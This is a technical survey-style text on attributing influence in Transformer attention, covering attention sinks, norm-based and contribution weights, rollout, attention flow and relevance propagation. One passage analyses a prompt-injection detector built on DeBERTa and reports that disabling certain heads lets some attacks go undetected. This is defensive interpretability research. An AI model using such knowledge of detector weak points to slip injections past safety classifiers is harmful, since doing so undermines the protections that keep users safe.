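According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the usual explanation for sinks is that softmax makes every row of weights sum to 1, so a head has to distribute all its attention even when no position holds anything it could use. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and puts its weight on the start marker when there are none. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but gives nearly all its weight to the first position on Wikipedia text. A large weight on the sink mostly means that the head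 is idle at that step.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites both heads and proves that a simplified version of their task requires a sink. The input consists of a start marker, tokens with random content, and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. A one-layer softmax model can bring its worst error on this task close to zero only if it puts nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

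The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives a noticeable weight to some content token at an ordinary position. The output has to be zero at that position, so the token's value vector must be almost zero (the proof rules out the case where several large vectors cancel). But at the trigger, the same value vectors have to supply the content for the average, which they can't do if they are almost zero. Only the start marker's value vector can be zero without affecting the average, because the average leaves that token out.

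ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with 0 and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, solves the same task with no weight on the start marker. Ran-Milo also trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, and they behaved as predicted. With more layers, the theorem only guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head put almost no weight on the start marker. The theorem covers one artificial task, so it shows that idle heads can make sinks necessary, but not that every sink in a language model comes from an idle head.

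### Why the first token and the full stop

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how some positions become sinks in Llama and Qwen models. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify, making a few of its entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Before the next attention step, the model rescales every vector to a fixed length. The huge entries take up nearly all of that length, so whatever distinguished the token almost disappears. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these huge entries when placed first.

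Full stops and line breaks can also become attention sinks. In early layers, many heads at these positions give most of their weight to the position itself, which leaves it nearly as isolated from other tokens as the first token is. In both cases, the resulting vector hardly varies between prompts, so its key hardly varies either. Heads can learn queries that lie close to this fixed key, so that the sink gets the weight by default.

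Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. In the standard design, 46.0% of heads treated the first token as a sink. Adding a second normalisation step at the end of each block reduced the largest entries from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of sink heads at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately reduced the largest entry to 153, and the share of sink heads rose to 61.0%. Huge entries are therefore one way to produce a sink, but sinks also form without them. Head size had a much larger effect. With 8 numbers per head instead of 128, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, perhaps because such small heads cannot keep the sink's key separate from the others. The models with these smaller heads also predicted text worse.

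Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks can be suppressed without harming the model, while Ran-Milo calls them necessary. The two claims are compatible because Ran-Milo's theorem applies to softmax heads that have no other way to output zero.

### Models that can switch a head off

Several designs provide such a means. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Miller proposed in 2023 to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax. With a constant of 1 and scores $s_j$, the weights become

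$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{1 + \sum_m \exp(s_m)}$$

If three positions all have a score of −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. The changed version gives each about 0.017, so the head passes on very little. *Softpick* (2025) uses a rectified softmax that allows weights of exactly zero. In a model with 340 million parameters, heads that had been sinks under softmax either responded only to specific trigger tokens or shut off completely.

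*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a gate, a set of numbers that depend on the query step and are often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. Sun and colleagues also found that gates computed from the current position's vector greatly reduced the share of sink heads.

These designs affect entity scores differently. With Miller's softmax or Softpick, an idle head has small weights, so it automatically contributes little to a sum. With gating, the weights in each row still sum to 1, and the gate is applied afterwards. A word can have a weight of 0.6 but contribute almost nothing because the head's gate is 0.01. In an ordinary model, a visible sink warns that a head is idle. Gated models lack this warning, so anyone summing attention weights has to combine them with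 the gates first.

### Dropping the sink and its risks

The usual repair in existing models is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to 1 again. If $A_{is}$ is the sink's weight, the new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}}$$

The rescaling undoes what the sink was for. Suppose an idle head gives 0.98 to the sink, 0.015 to word A and 0.005 to word B, and a busy head gives 0.10 to the sink, 0.30 to A and 0.60 to B:

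| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum without the sink, not rescaled | 0.315 | 0.605 |
| Sum without the sink, rescaled | 1.083 | 0.917 |

Rescaling multiplies the idle head's weights by 50, which raises A's score above B's. When the score is a sum over heads, dropping the sink without rescaling the other weights is safer.

Choosing which positions to drop is also harder than it looks. Many studies of BERT excluded its special tokens (the summary token and a separator called [SEP]) and looked only at attention between words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) objects that if the model uses the special tokens, conclusions drawn from the remaining weights aren't warranted. In BERT every position can attend to every other, so a separator can hold a summary of the whole text.

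In a model with a causal mask, the first token can't summarise anything because it never receives information from later tokens, but a full stop can summarise the sentence before it because it can attend to all of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that models use full stops this way. Removing all punctuation from the ranking as "sinks" might therefore discard most of a sentence's score. The same caution applies to images. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes sinks on image patches that carry little information of their own, but it also cites an analysis arguing that sinks encode global information that shapes the model's output.

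One way to decide is to compare the token's vector with the start marker's. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) treats a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between the two is above 0.95, which means they point in almost the same direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) In the layers where a full stop meets this criterion, it has lost nearly everything specific to its sentence. A full stop that doesn't meet it may hold a summary of the sentence, so it seems reasonable to count its weight towards the sentence.

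Leaving the start marker out of a ranking is different from deleting it from the prompt. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that deleting it can badly degrade models trained with one, even though many of the heads that attend to it can be removed with little harm. A removal test would therefore rate the marker as highly influential. But the marker is the same in every prompt, so it can't explain why two prompts led to different answers.

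### The length of the value vector

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2.0. The first adds a vector of length 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the head's output. The second adds one of length 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60, which is more than eight times as long, even though the second token has less than half the weight.

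Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using these lengths as scores. The vector that counts is the value vector after the head's part of the output matrix, because that is what the head adds to the position. Writing it as $\tilde v_j$, the output and the norm-based score are

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \|A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

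This measure would rank tokens exactly as attention does if all the vectors had the same length, but in BERT their lengths vary. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was on average 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could contribute about 13 times as much as another with the same attention weight.

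For the separator token [SEP], the vectors also tended to be short where the attention weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for the summary token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. These special tokens and punctuation marks dominate the attention weights in many of BERT's layers, but their contribution was generally small when measured by the norm-based score. This explains why Clark and colleagues had found that changing the large weights on [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions.

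Common words in general had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of words like "the" through the value vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the scores on a German-to-English Transformer by matching each English word with the German word that scored highest for it. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% for attention weights and 25.0% for norm-based scores. Two conventional alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. These figures measure agreement with alignments made by people, so they are mostly evidence of plausibility.

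The alignment experiment also shows why the choice of query step matters. The good results came from the attention row for the step where the English word enters the model. The row for the step that generates the word had an error rate of 41.4% even in its best layer. So the weights in an early layer at the generating step may mostly concern the previous word, as they did in this translator.

Adding up a word's norms (vector lengths) across heads can overstate its contribution. If a word adds the vector (1, 0) in one head and (−1, 0) in another, the lengths sum to 2, but the vectors sum to zero and the word adds nothing to the layer's output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up a word's vectors from all the heads in a layer before taking the length. Vectors from different words can also cancel, but adding those together first would not help, because the score is meant to tell the words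 apart.

### Direction and sign

If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their value vectors are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), they add (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so the head's output is (0.5, 0). The tokens contribute +200% and −100% of that output, even though their attention weights are equal. Norm-based scores rank the first token higher (1.0 to 0.5), but they don't show that the second token's contribution points in the opposite direction from the output.

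Cunningham and Muça Cirone turn this into a general measure. The length of the output equals the sum of what each token adds along the output's own direction:

$$\|o_i\| = \frac{o_i \cdot o_i}{\|o_i\|} = \sum_j \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j)}{\|o_i\|}$$

Dividing both sides by $\|o_i\|$ gives shares that sum to 1, which they call contribution weights:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\;\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

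The second form follows from the definition of the cosine. It writes the share as the product of the attention weight, the value vector's length relative to the output, and how well the two vectors line up. For the second token in the example, this is 0.5 × (1/0.5) × (−1) = −1, or −100%. Unlike an attention weight, a share can be negative or exceed 100%.

The shares can also be computed for a whole layer. In that case, $o_i$ is the sum of all heads' outputs, and the shares sum to 1 across all tokens and heads. A head that adds little to the layer's output then gets a small total share, whereas attention weights have the same total in every head.

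Cunningham and Muça Cirone fitted simple regressions to the contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B to find out how much each factor matters. For all tokens but the first, attention alone accounted for 45% of the variance. Multiplying attention by the relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying by the alignment instead raised it to 83%, so direction adds more than length. For the first token, attention accounted for only 8%.

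They also compared four scores in removal tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: attention weights, norm-based scores, norm-based scores divided by the length of the layer's output, and contribution weights. In each layer, they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and every share of tokens removed, because removing the tokens they scored highest raised perplexity the most and removing those they scored lowest raised it the least. Attention weights did worst. On several question-answering tasks, more low-scoring tokens could also be removed before Llama's accuracy fell when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight.

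The main tests left the sinks in place. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone also allowed sinks to be removed, removing tokens in order of attention weight made the models collapse at once, because the sinks ranked highest. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, and performance declined more gradually. But in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the scores ranked some of them so low that removing the lowest-ranked tokens first hurt performance early.

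These results are good evidence that the value vectors matter, but weaker evidence about the sign of a token's contribution, because the tests ranked tokens by the absolute value of that contribution. The tests also resemble the score, since both concern what a value vector adds to a layer's output. Neither involves removing a word from the prompt, so a ranking of documents by contribution weights would still need to be tested by removing documents.

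Even within one head, a token's contribution weight can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose three tokens add (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the output. The output is (2, 0), so the first token gets 100% and the other two get 0%. But removing the second token changes the output to (2, −1), because it no longer cancels the third.

### Sinks that cancel other tokens

The first token of Llama-3.1-8B matters much less when measured by contribution weight than by attention weight. Its average attention weight was 0.708, its norm-based share was 0.159 and its contribution was 0.142. (The paper gives the same three numbers for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.) In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the contribution (0.243) was higher than the norm-based share (0.147), so taking direction into account doesn't always lower the first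 token's share further.

The sink's remaining contribution still affects the model. Its value vector pointed slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine similarity about −0.2), while the other tokens' value vectors had an average similarity of about +0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the many small weights on other tokens add up to an unwanted push in their shared direction, and that the sink cancels it. When they gradually reduced the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily, whereas it would have changed little if the sink were purely passive.

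A head's output can be smallest when some attention weight remains on tokens other than the sink. Suppose the sink's value is −0.2 and the other tokens' average value is +1 along the same line. With a weight of α on the sink, the output is −0.2α + (1 − α), which is zero when α is about 0.83 and −0.2 when α = 1. The paper reports the same pattern in real heads.

The example also shows a weakness of contribution weights computed within a single head. At α = 0.8, the sink adds −0.16 and the others add 0.20, so the output is 0.04. The contributions are then −400% and +500%, although the head's output is almost zero. Contribution weights computed over the whole layer are more sensible here. If all heads together have an output of 2 along the same line, the shares are −8% and +10%.

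Since the first token's vector is the same whatever text follows, its value works like a constant that each head can add in varying amounts. The model depends on this constant, but it contains no information about the prompt.

### Heads that push towards opposite classes

Contribution weights compare each token with the output of its layer. A token can reinforce that output and still make the model's final answer less likely, if the layer's output itself makes that answer less likely. For a classifier, one can instead compare a head's output directly with the direction that separates the classes.

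Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) did this for a 12-layer classifier, based on the DeBERTa model, that detects prompt injections, which are prompts designed to make a language model misbehave. They tested it on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. If *w* is the difference between the final layer's weights for "injection" and "benign", and $H_{kh}$ is the output of head *h* in layer *k*, the head's push is

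$$\Delta_{kh} = w \cdot H_{kh}$$

A positive value favours "injection" and a negative one favours "benign". Their influence score multiplies the push by the head's share of its layer's attention output, $C_{kh}$, and by the layer's share of the total across layers, $a_k$:

$$S_{kh} = \Delta_{kh}\; C_{kh}\; a_k$$

A few heads in the last two layers had the strongest effects, and some of them pushed the prediction towards different labels on different prompts. Among benign prompts that the classifier recognised correctly, head 6 of the last layer had both the highest average score towards "injection" (0.06) and the strongest towards "benign" (−0.04). On benign prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged, the same head's average score towards "injection" was 0.13. The effects towards the two labels often stayed balanced until the final layers.

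Adding up a word's attention weights across heads doesn't show how the word affects the prediction. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, and the word counts as evidence of an attack in one head and as evidence against an attack in the other, its total is 1.0 even when the two effects cancel.

To test the score, Bouger and colleagues disabled the top six heads for each group of correctly classified prompts. They compared their combined score with the push alone and the contribution alone. A negative number in the last column means the classifier recognised more benign prompts than before.

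| Heads chosen for | Chosen by | Fall in F1 | Attacks no longer detected | Benign prompts no longer recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Push only | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Contribution only | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Recognised benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Recognised benign prompts | Push only | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
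| Recognised benign prompts | Contribution only | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

For detected attacks, the combined score identified the most important heads. For benign prompts, disabling the heads chosen by the push alone lowered F1 more, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion that combining the two lowers performance most. The heads chosen for benign prompts also weren't specific to them. With those heads disabled, the model stopped recognising only 9 of about 20,400 benign prompts, but it missed 138 attacks it had detected before. All the effects are small, probably because other heads can compensate.

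The score ranks heads, but the same projection can rank words. A head's output is a sum over key steps, so its push splits into one signed term per token:

$$\Delta_{kh} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot \tilde v_j)$$

These terms have the same form as the weight times position score in the recurrent models of 2019. They are less reliable in a deep model because later layers transform a head's output. A direction that represents "injection" at the end of the model may represent something else in layer 2. Bouger and colleagues call this their main limitation and suggest learning a separate projection for each layer.

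### Accounting for the rest of the layer

All the scores so far measure what attention adds to a position, not what the residual connection carries forward. Suppose a position's vector is (3, 0) and attention adds (1, 0). Attention supplies a quarter of the new vector, (4, 0), so a word that accounts for 60% of the attention output accounts for 15% of the total. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) extended their norms to include this connection and the normalisation step in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They found that attention between tokens changes the vectors less than researchers had assumed, which helps explain why discarding the learned attention patterns often does little harm.

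Normalisation can be split among the tokens exactly, provided that its scale stays fixed. If $z_j$ is the part of the vector that comes from token *j*, then

$$\text{LN}\Big(\sum_j z_j\Big) = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{z_j - \text{mean}(z_j)}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the complete vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Removing a token would also change $\sigma$, so the terms describe the actual run, not a run without the token.

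ALTI, a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, starts from the same parts but scores them by their distance from the result *r*:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, r) = \max\big(0,\ \|r\|_1 - \|z_j - r\|_1\big)$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives shares. For example, the parts (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4) add up to (1, 1), so their proximities are 1.4 and 0.6, and their shares are 70% and 30%. A long vector that points the wrong way gets a share of zero, which is an improvement on using norms. ALTI then combines the shares of successive layers with rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices to follow indirect paths.

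But proximity is never negative, so it can't show how strongly a token opposes the result. It also falls when a token overshoots the result. In the example with contributions of +200% and −100%, both tokens have a proximity of 0, even the first, because its vector (1, 0) is as far from the result (0.5, 0) as the zero vector is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone similarly object that distances don't distinguish reinforcement from cancellation and don't split the output into parts that add up to it.

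GlobEnc (Modarressi et al., 2022) again uses norms but covers more of the layer. It adds the second residual connection, which bypasses the feed-forward network, and the normalisation step that follows, but not the feed-forward network itself. It also uses rollout to combine layers. At the NLP Colloquium (2024), a Japanese seminar series, Kobayashi presented a study that extends the norm-based analysis to feed-forward blocks.

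DecompX, also by Modarressi and colleagues (2023), replaces rollout. It keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries these vectors through all the layers, so their signs and directions are still available at the end. It also includes the feed-forward networks and the final classification layer, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each class.

The difficulty is the activation function in the feed-forward network, which isn't linear, so its output doesn't split neatly among the tokens. For each input *x*, DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero that has the correct output at *x*, and multiplies each token's part of *x* by the line's slope. For example, the activation function ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If two tokens contribute +3 and −2, the total is 1 and the output is also 1, so the parts stay +3 and −2. If they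 contribute +2 and −3, the total is −1 and the output is 0, so the slope is 0 and both parts become 0, even though the output would have been 2 without the second token.

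## Following influence through many layers

Suppose an input consists of three tokens, a, b and y, and a model with two layers computes its answer at y. Each layer has one head, with these weights:

| Query step | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, position *y* attends mostly to position *b*. But the vector at *b* already contains information from position *a*, because 90% of *b*'s attention in layer 1 went to *a*. Summing *y*'s weights over both layers produces a score of 0.2 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, so this method attributes to *b* all the information that travelled from *a* through *b* to *y*.

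Mixing makes upper-layer weights hard to use in trained models too. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They compared the summary token's attention weights with blank-out scores, a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token with a placeholder. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform, probably because the vectors at all positions carried similar information by then.

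### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's simplest remedy is attention rollout, which assumes that each layer mixes the positions in proportion to its attention weights. It has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, from the last to the first.

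$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_h A[l,h] + 0.5\, I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)}\,\hat A^{(1)}$$

In the example, averaging with the identity matrix changes b's row in layer 1 to (0.45, 0.55, 0) and y's row to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). In layer 2, y's row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The matrix product then multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

| Path from y | To a | To b |
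|---|---|---|
| Through position a | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| Through position b | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| Through position y | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275 |
| Total | 0.2575 | 0.2475 |

The remaining 0.495 stays with y. Token a now ranks slightly above b, although y gives it little weight directly.

This ranking assumes that attention supplies exactly half of each new vector. If it supplies a share *r*, a scores $0.2r + 0.63r^2$ and b scores $0.9r - 0.81r^2$, so b ranks first whenever *r* is below about 0.49. With no residual connection (*r* = 1), a would score 0.83 and b would score 0.09. The real share varies between layers and positions, and the norm-based analysis of BERT in the previous section suggests that attention often contributes much less than half. Kibria and colleagues list residual connections (also called skip connections) among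 the parts of Transformers that explanation studies have not examined thoroughly.

For the verb task, rollout over all six layers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the blank-out scores, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without any multiplication. Correlations with gradients followed a similar pattern, with 0.54 for rollout, 0.46 for the last layer and 0.53 for the first. For a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences, the correlations with gradients were very low for every method (0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights).

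Rollout also has a problem in models with a causal mask. The first position attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other position gives 70% of its attention to the first token in every layer, rollout moves 35% of the remaining share to that token per layer. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together hold $0.65^{32}$, or about one millionth, of the total. Leaving the first token out of the final ranking makes the other scores visible again, but the same mechanism favours early tokens in general. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask and warned that both of their methods would need a correction for this bias.

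### Attention flow

Their other method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the output position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can therefore carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

With the same averaged matrices in the example, the flow to a is 0.05 through position a, 0.4 through b and 0.05 through y, for a total of 0.5. The flow to b is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the flow to y is 0.55. These scores sum to 1.5 because each is calculated separately with the full capacity of every pipe available, so they are not shares of a total. Adding up the paths works here because they have no pipes in common. In deeper models the paths overlap, and finding the largest flow takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

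On the verb task, attention flow agreed with blank-out scores in the last layer about as well as rollout did (0.70), and it agreed with gradients better than rollout did (0.61 versus 0.54). It also spreads its scores more evenly over the most attended tokens, so it is better at picking out a group of important words than at ranking the words within that group.

Abnar and Zuidema report that running time is proportional to $Ln^2$ for rollout and $L^2n^4$ for attention flow, for *L* layers and *n* tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore makes rollout take four times as long and attention flow sixteen times as long. These rollout figures are for following a single output position, while multiplying the full matrices takes about $Ln^3$ operations. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest saving time by skipping or averaging layers and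 by merging neighbouring tokens.

Metzger and colleagues also extended attention flow to models that generate text, where an early token has more routes to the output than a late one. If all capacities equal *c* and there are at least two layers, a token at position *m* can send (*n* − *m*)*c* to the position that predicts token *n*. They want every token to score *c* in this case, which dividing by *n* − *m* would achieve. But the divisor printed in the paper simplifies to a number that doesn't depend on *m*. This may be a misprint, but used as written, it would not remove the advantage of early tokens.

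### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A player's value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{players before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big]$$

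Here $v$ gives the payoff for any group of players. The Shapley values add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal values, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. In model explanations, the players are tokens and the payoff is usually some property of the model's output. Shapley values handle redundant passages better than leave-one-out, but computing them exactly normally requires running the model on every possible subset of tokens.

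In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claim that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players are tokens from the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the included players. They argue that tokens in the same layer have no connections to one another, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

Metzger and colleagues found a counterexample. Suppose a position in the next layer can take 0.5 from each of two tokens but can pass on only 0.5 in total. The maximum flow is 0.5 whether it comes from either token alone or from both together. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may give 0.5 to one token and nothing to the other. They fix this by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows, which gives each token 0.5.

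In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) agree that the original claim fails, because the maximum flow often isn't unique. They add a small penalty that grows as a pipe nears empty or full. This leaves only one best solution, which in the example gives each token about 0.25. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, again for a payoff that adds up the flows of the included tokens.

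But both repairs make the claim true by definition. Any list of numbers, including plain attention weights, is the list of Shapley values for a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The penalty is still useful because it makes the scores reproducible. However, the payoff in all three papers is an amount of flow in the attention graph, not the model's output, so none of the proofs shows that a token with a high score influences the prediction.

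### What rollout leaves out

Rollout produces the same scores whichever output it is supposed to explain. If an image contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as estimating what reaches the summary token, regardless of which class gets the highest score. Attention flow also produces the same scores for every output when its capacities are plain attention weights.

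Rollout and attention flow also ignore the value vectors. They treat the feed-forward networks as leaving the mixture unchanged, although these networks can amplify what came from one token and erase what came from another. Like plain sums of attention weights, both methods never produce negative scores. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies the mathematical structure of rollout, therefore uses "influence" only for propagation as rollout defines it, not for exactly how the model's vectors change.

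### Gradient-weighted attention

The gradient of an output with respect to an attention weight measures how much the output would change if that weight grew slightly and the other weights in the layer stayed the same. Multiplying each weight by its gradient restores much of what rollout leaves out. If *f* is the output to be explained and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to the head's output at position *i*, then

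$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot \tilde v_j)$$

This follows because the head's output is the sum of the value vectors $\tilde v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. The product is large only if the value vector is long and points in a direction that affects *f*. It is negative if the vector lowers *f*. All the later layers, including the feed-forward networks, affect the product through $g_i$. Choosing a different class changes $g_i$ and therefore the scores. In the recurrent classifiers from the 2019 dispute, the product is the attention weight times the position score.

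Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, built gradients into rollout. They choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight, which takes one backward pass (a calculation that runs from the output back towards the input). They also assign each attention weight a relevance $R$, using a procedure described below. The rule at each attention layer is then

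$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\right)^+$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices, and the plus sign means replacing negative entries with zero. The scores are the summary token's row in the product of these matrices across the layers, which is computed as in rollout.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the approach to models that combine text with images and to models that translate one sequence into another. The rule for self-attention is simpler there, because it uses the attention weight itself in place of its relevance:

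$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot A^{(l,h)}\right)^+$$

In the example with a, b and y, a negative gradient on y's weight of 0.8 for position b would set that entry to zero. Neither a nor b would then get any credit for what reached y through position b.

Removing negative entries can overstate a word's influence. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads, with gradients of +2 and −2. The products are +1 and −1, so the net effect is zero, but the rule replaces the −1 with 0 and gives the word an average of 0.5. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for giving high scores to contributions that should have cancelled out, but their own rule can do the same because it discards negative contributions before averaging.

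In their main test, they ran an image-classifying Transformer on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
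|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.1 |
| Full method of Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Same, with attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Same, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |

Combining the layers scored only one or two points higher than using the last layer alone. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients. For this model, tailoring the explanation to a particular output seems to matter more than following the paths through the lower layers. The method's maps also overlapped with the marked objects by 62% on average, compared with 55% for rollout. That is mainly evidence of plausibility, because a classifier may rely on only part of an object or on its background.

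### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then divides each of those shares among the numbers one layer further down, until it reaches the input. For a layer that computes $z_i = \sum_j x_j w_{ji}$, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{z_i}\,R_i$$

If two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and that sum has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive relevances of +3 and −1. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what bias terms absorb. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance through unchanged.

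Early applications of LRP to Transformers were incomplete. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to find out which heads matter in a translation model, but stopped before reaching the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the feed-forward networks.

Residual connections are difficult to handle because large values from their two branches can nearly cancel. If one branch adds 1,001 and the other adds −1,000, the result is 1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches' relevance scores to keep them small. In this example, their formula gives each branch about +0.5, so the branch that lowered the result gets a positive score.

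At the attention layer, both factors of the product *AV* depend on the input. The basic rule gives the full relevance to the attention weights and then again to the value vectors, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues correct this by rescaling as well. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead gives half to each factor. If $V_{jp}$ is entry *p* of the value vector at position *j*, and $O_{ip}$ is the same entry of the head's output at position *i*, the weight $A_{ij}$ receives

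$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\,R_{ip}$$

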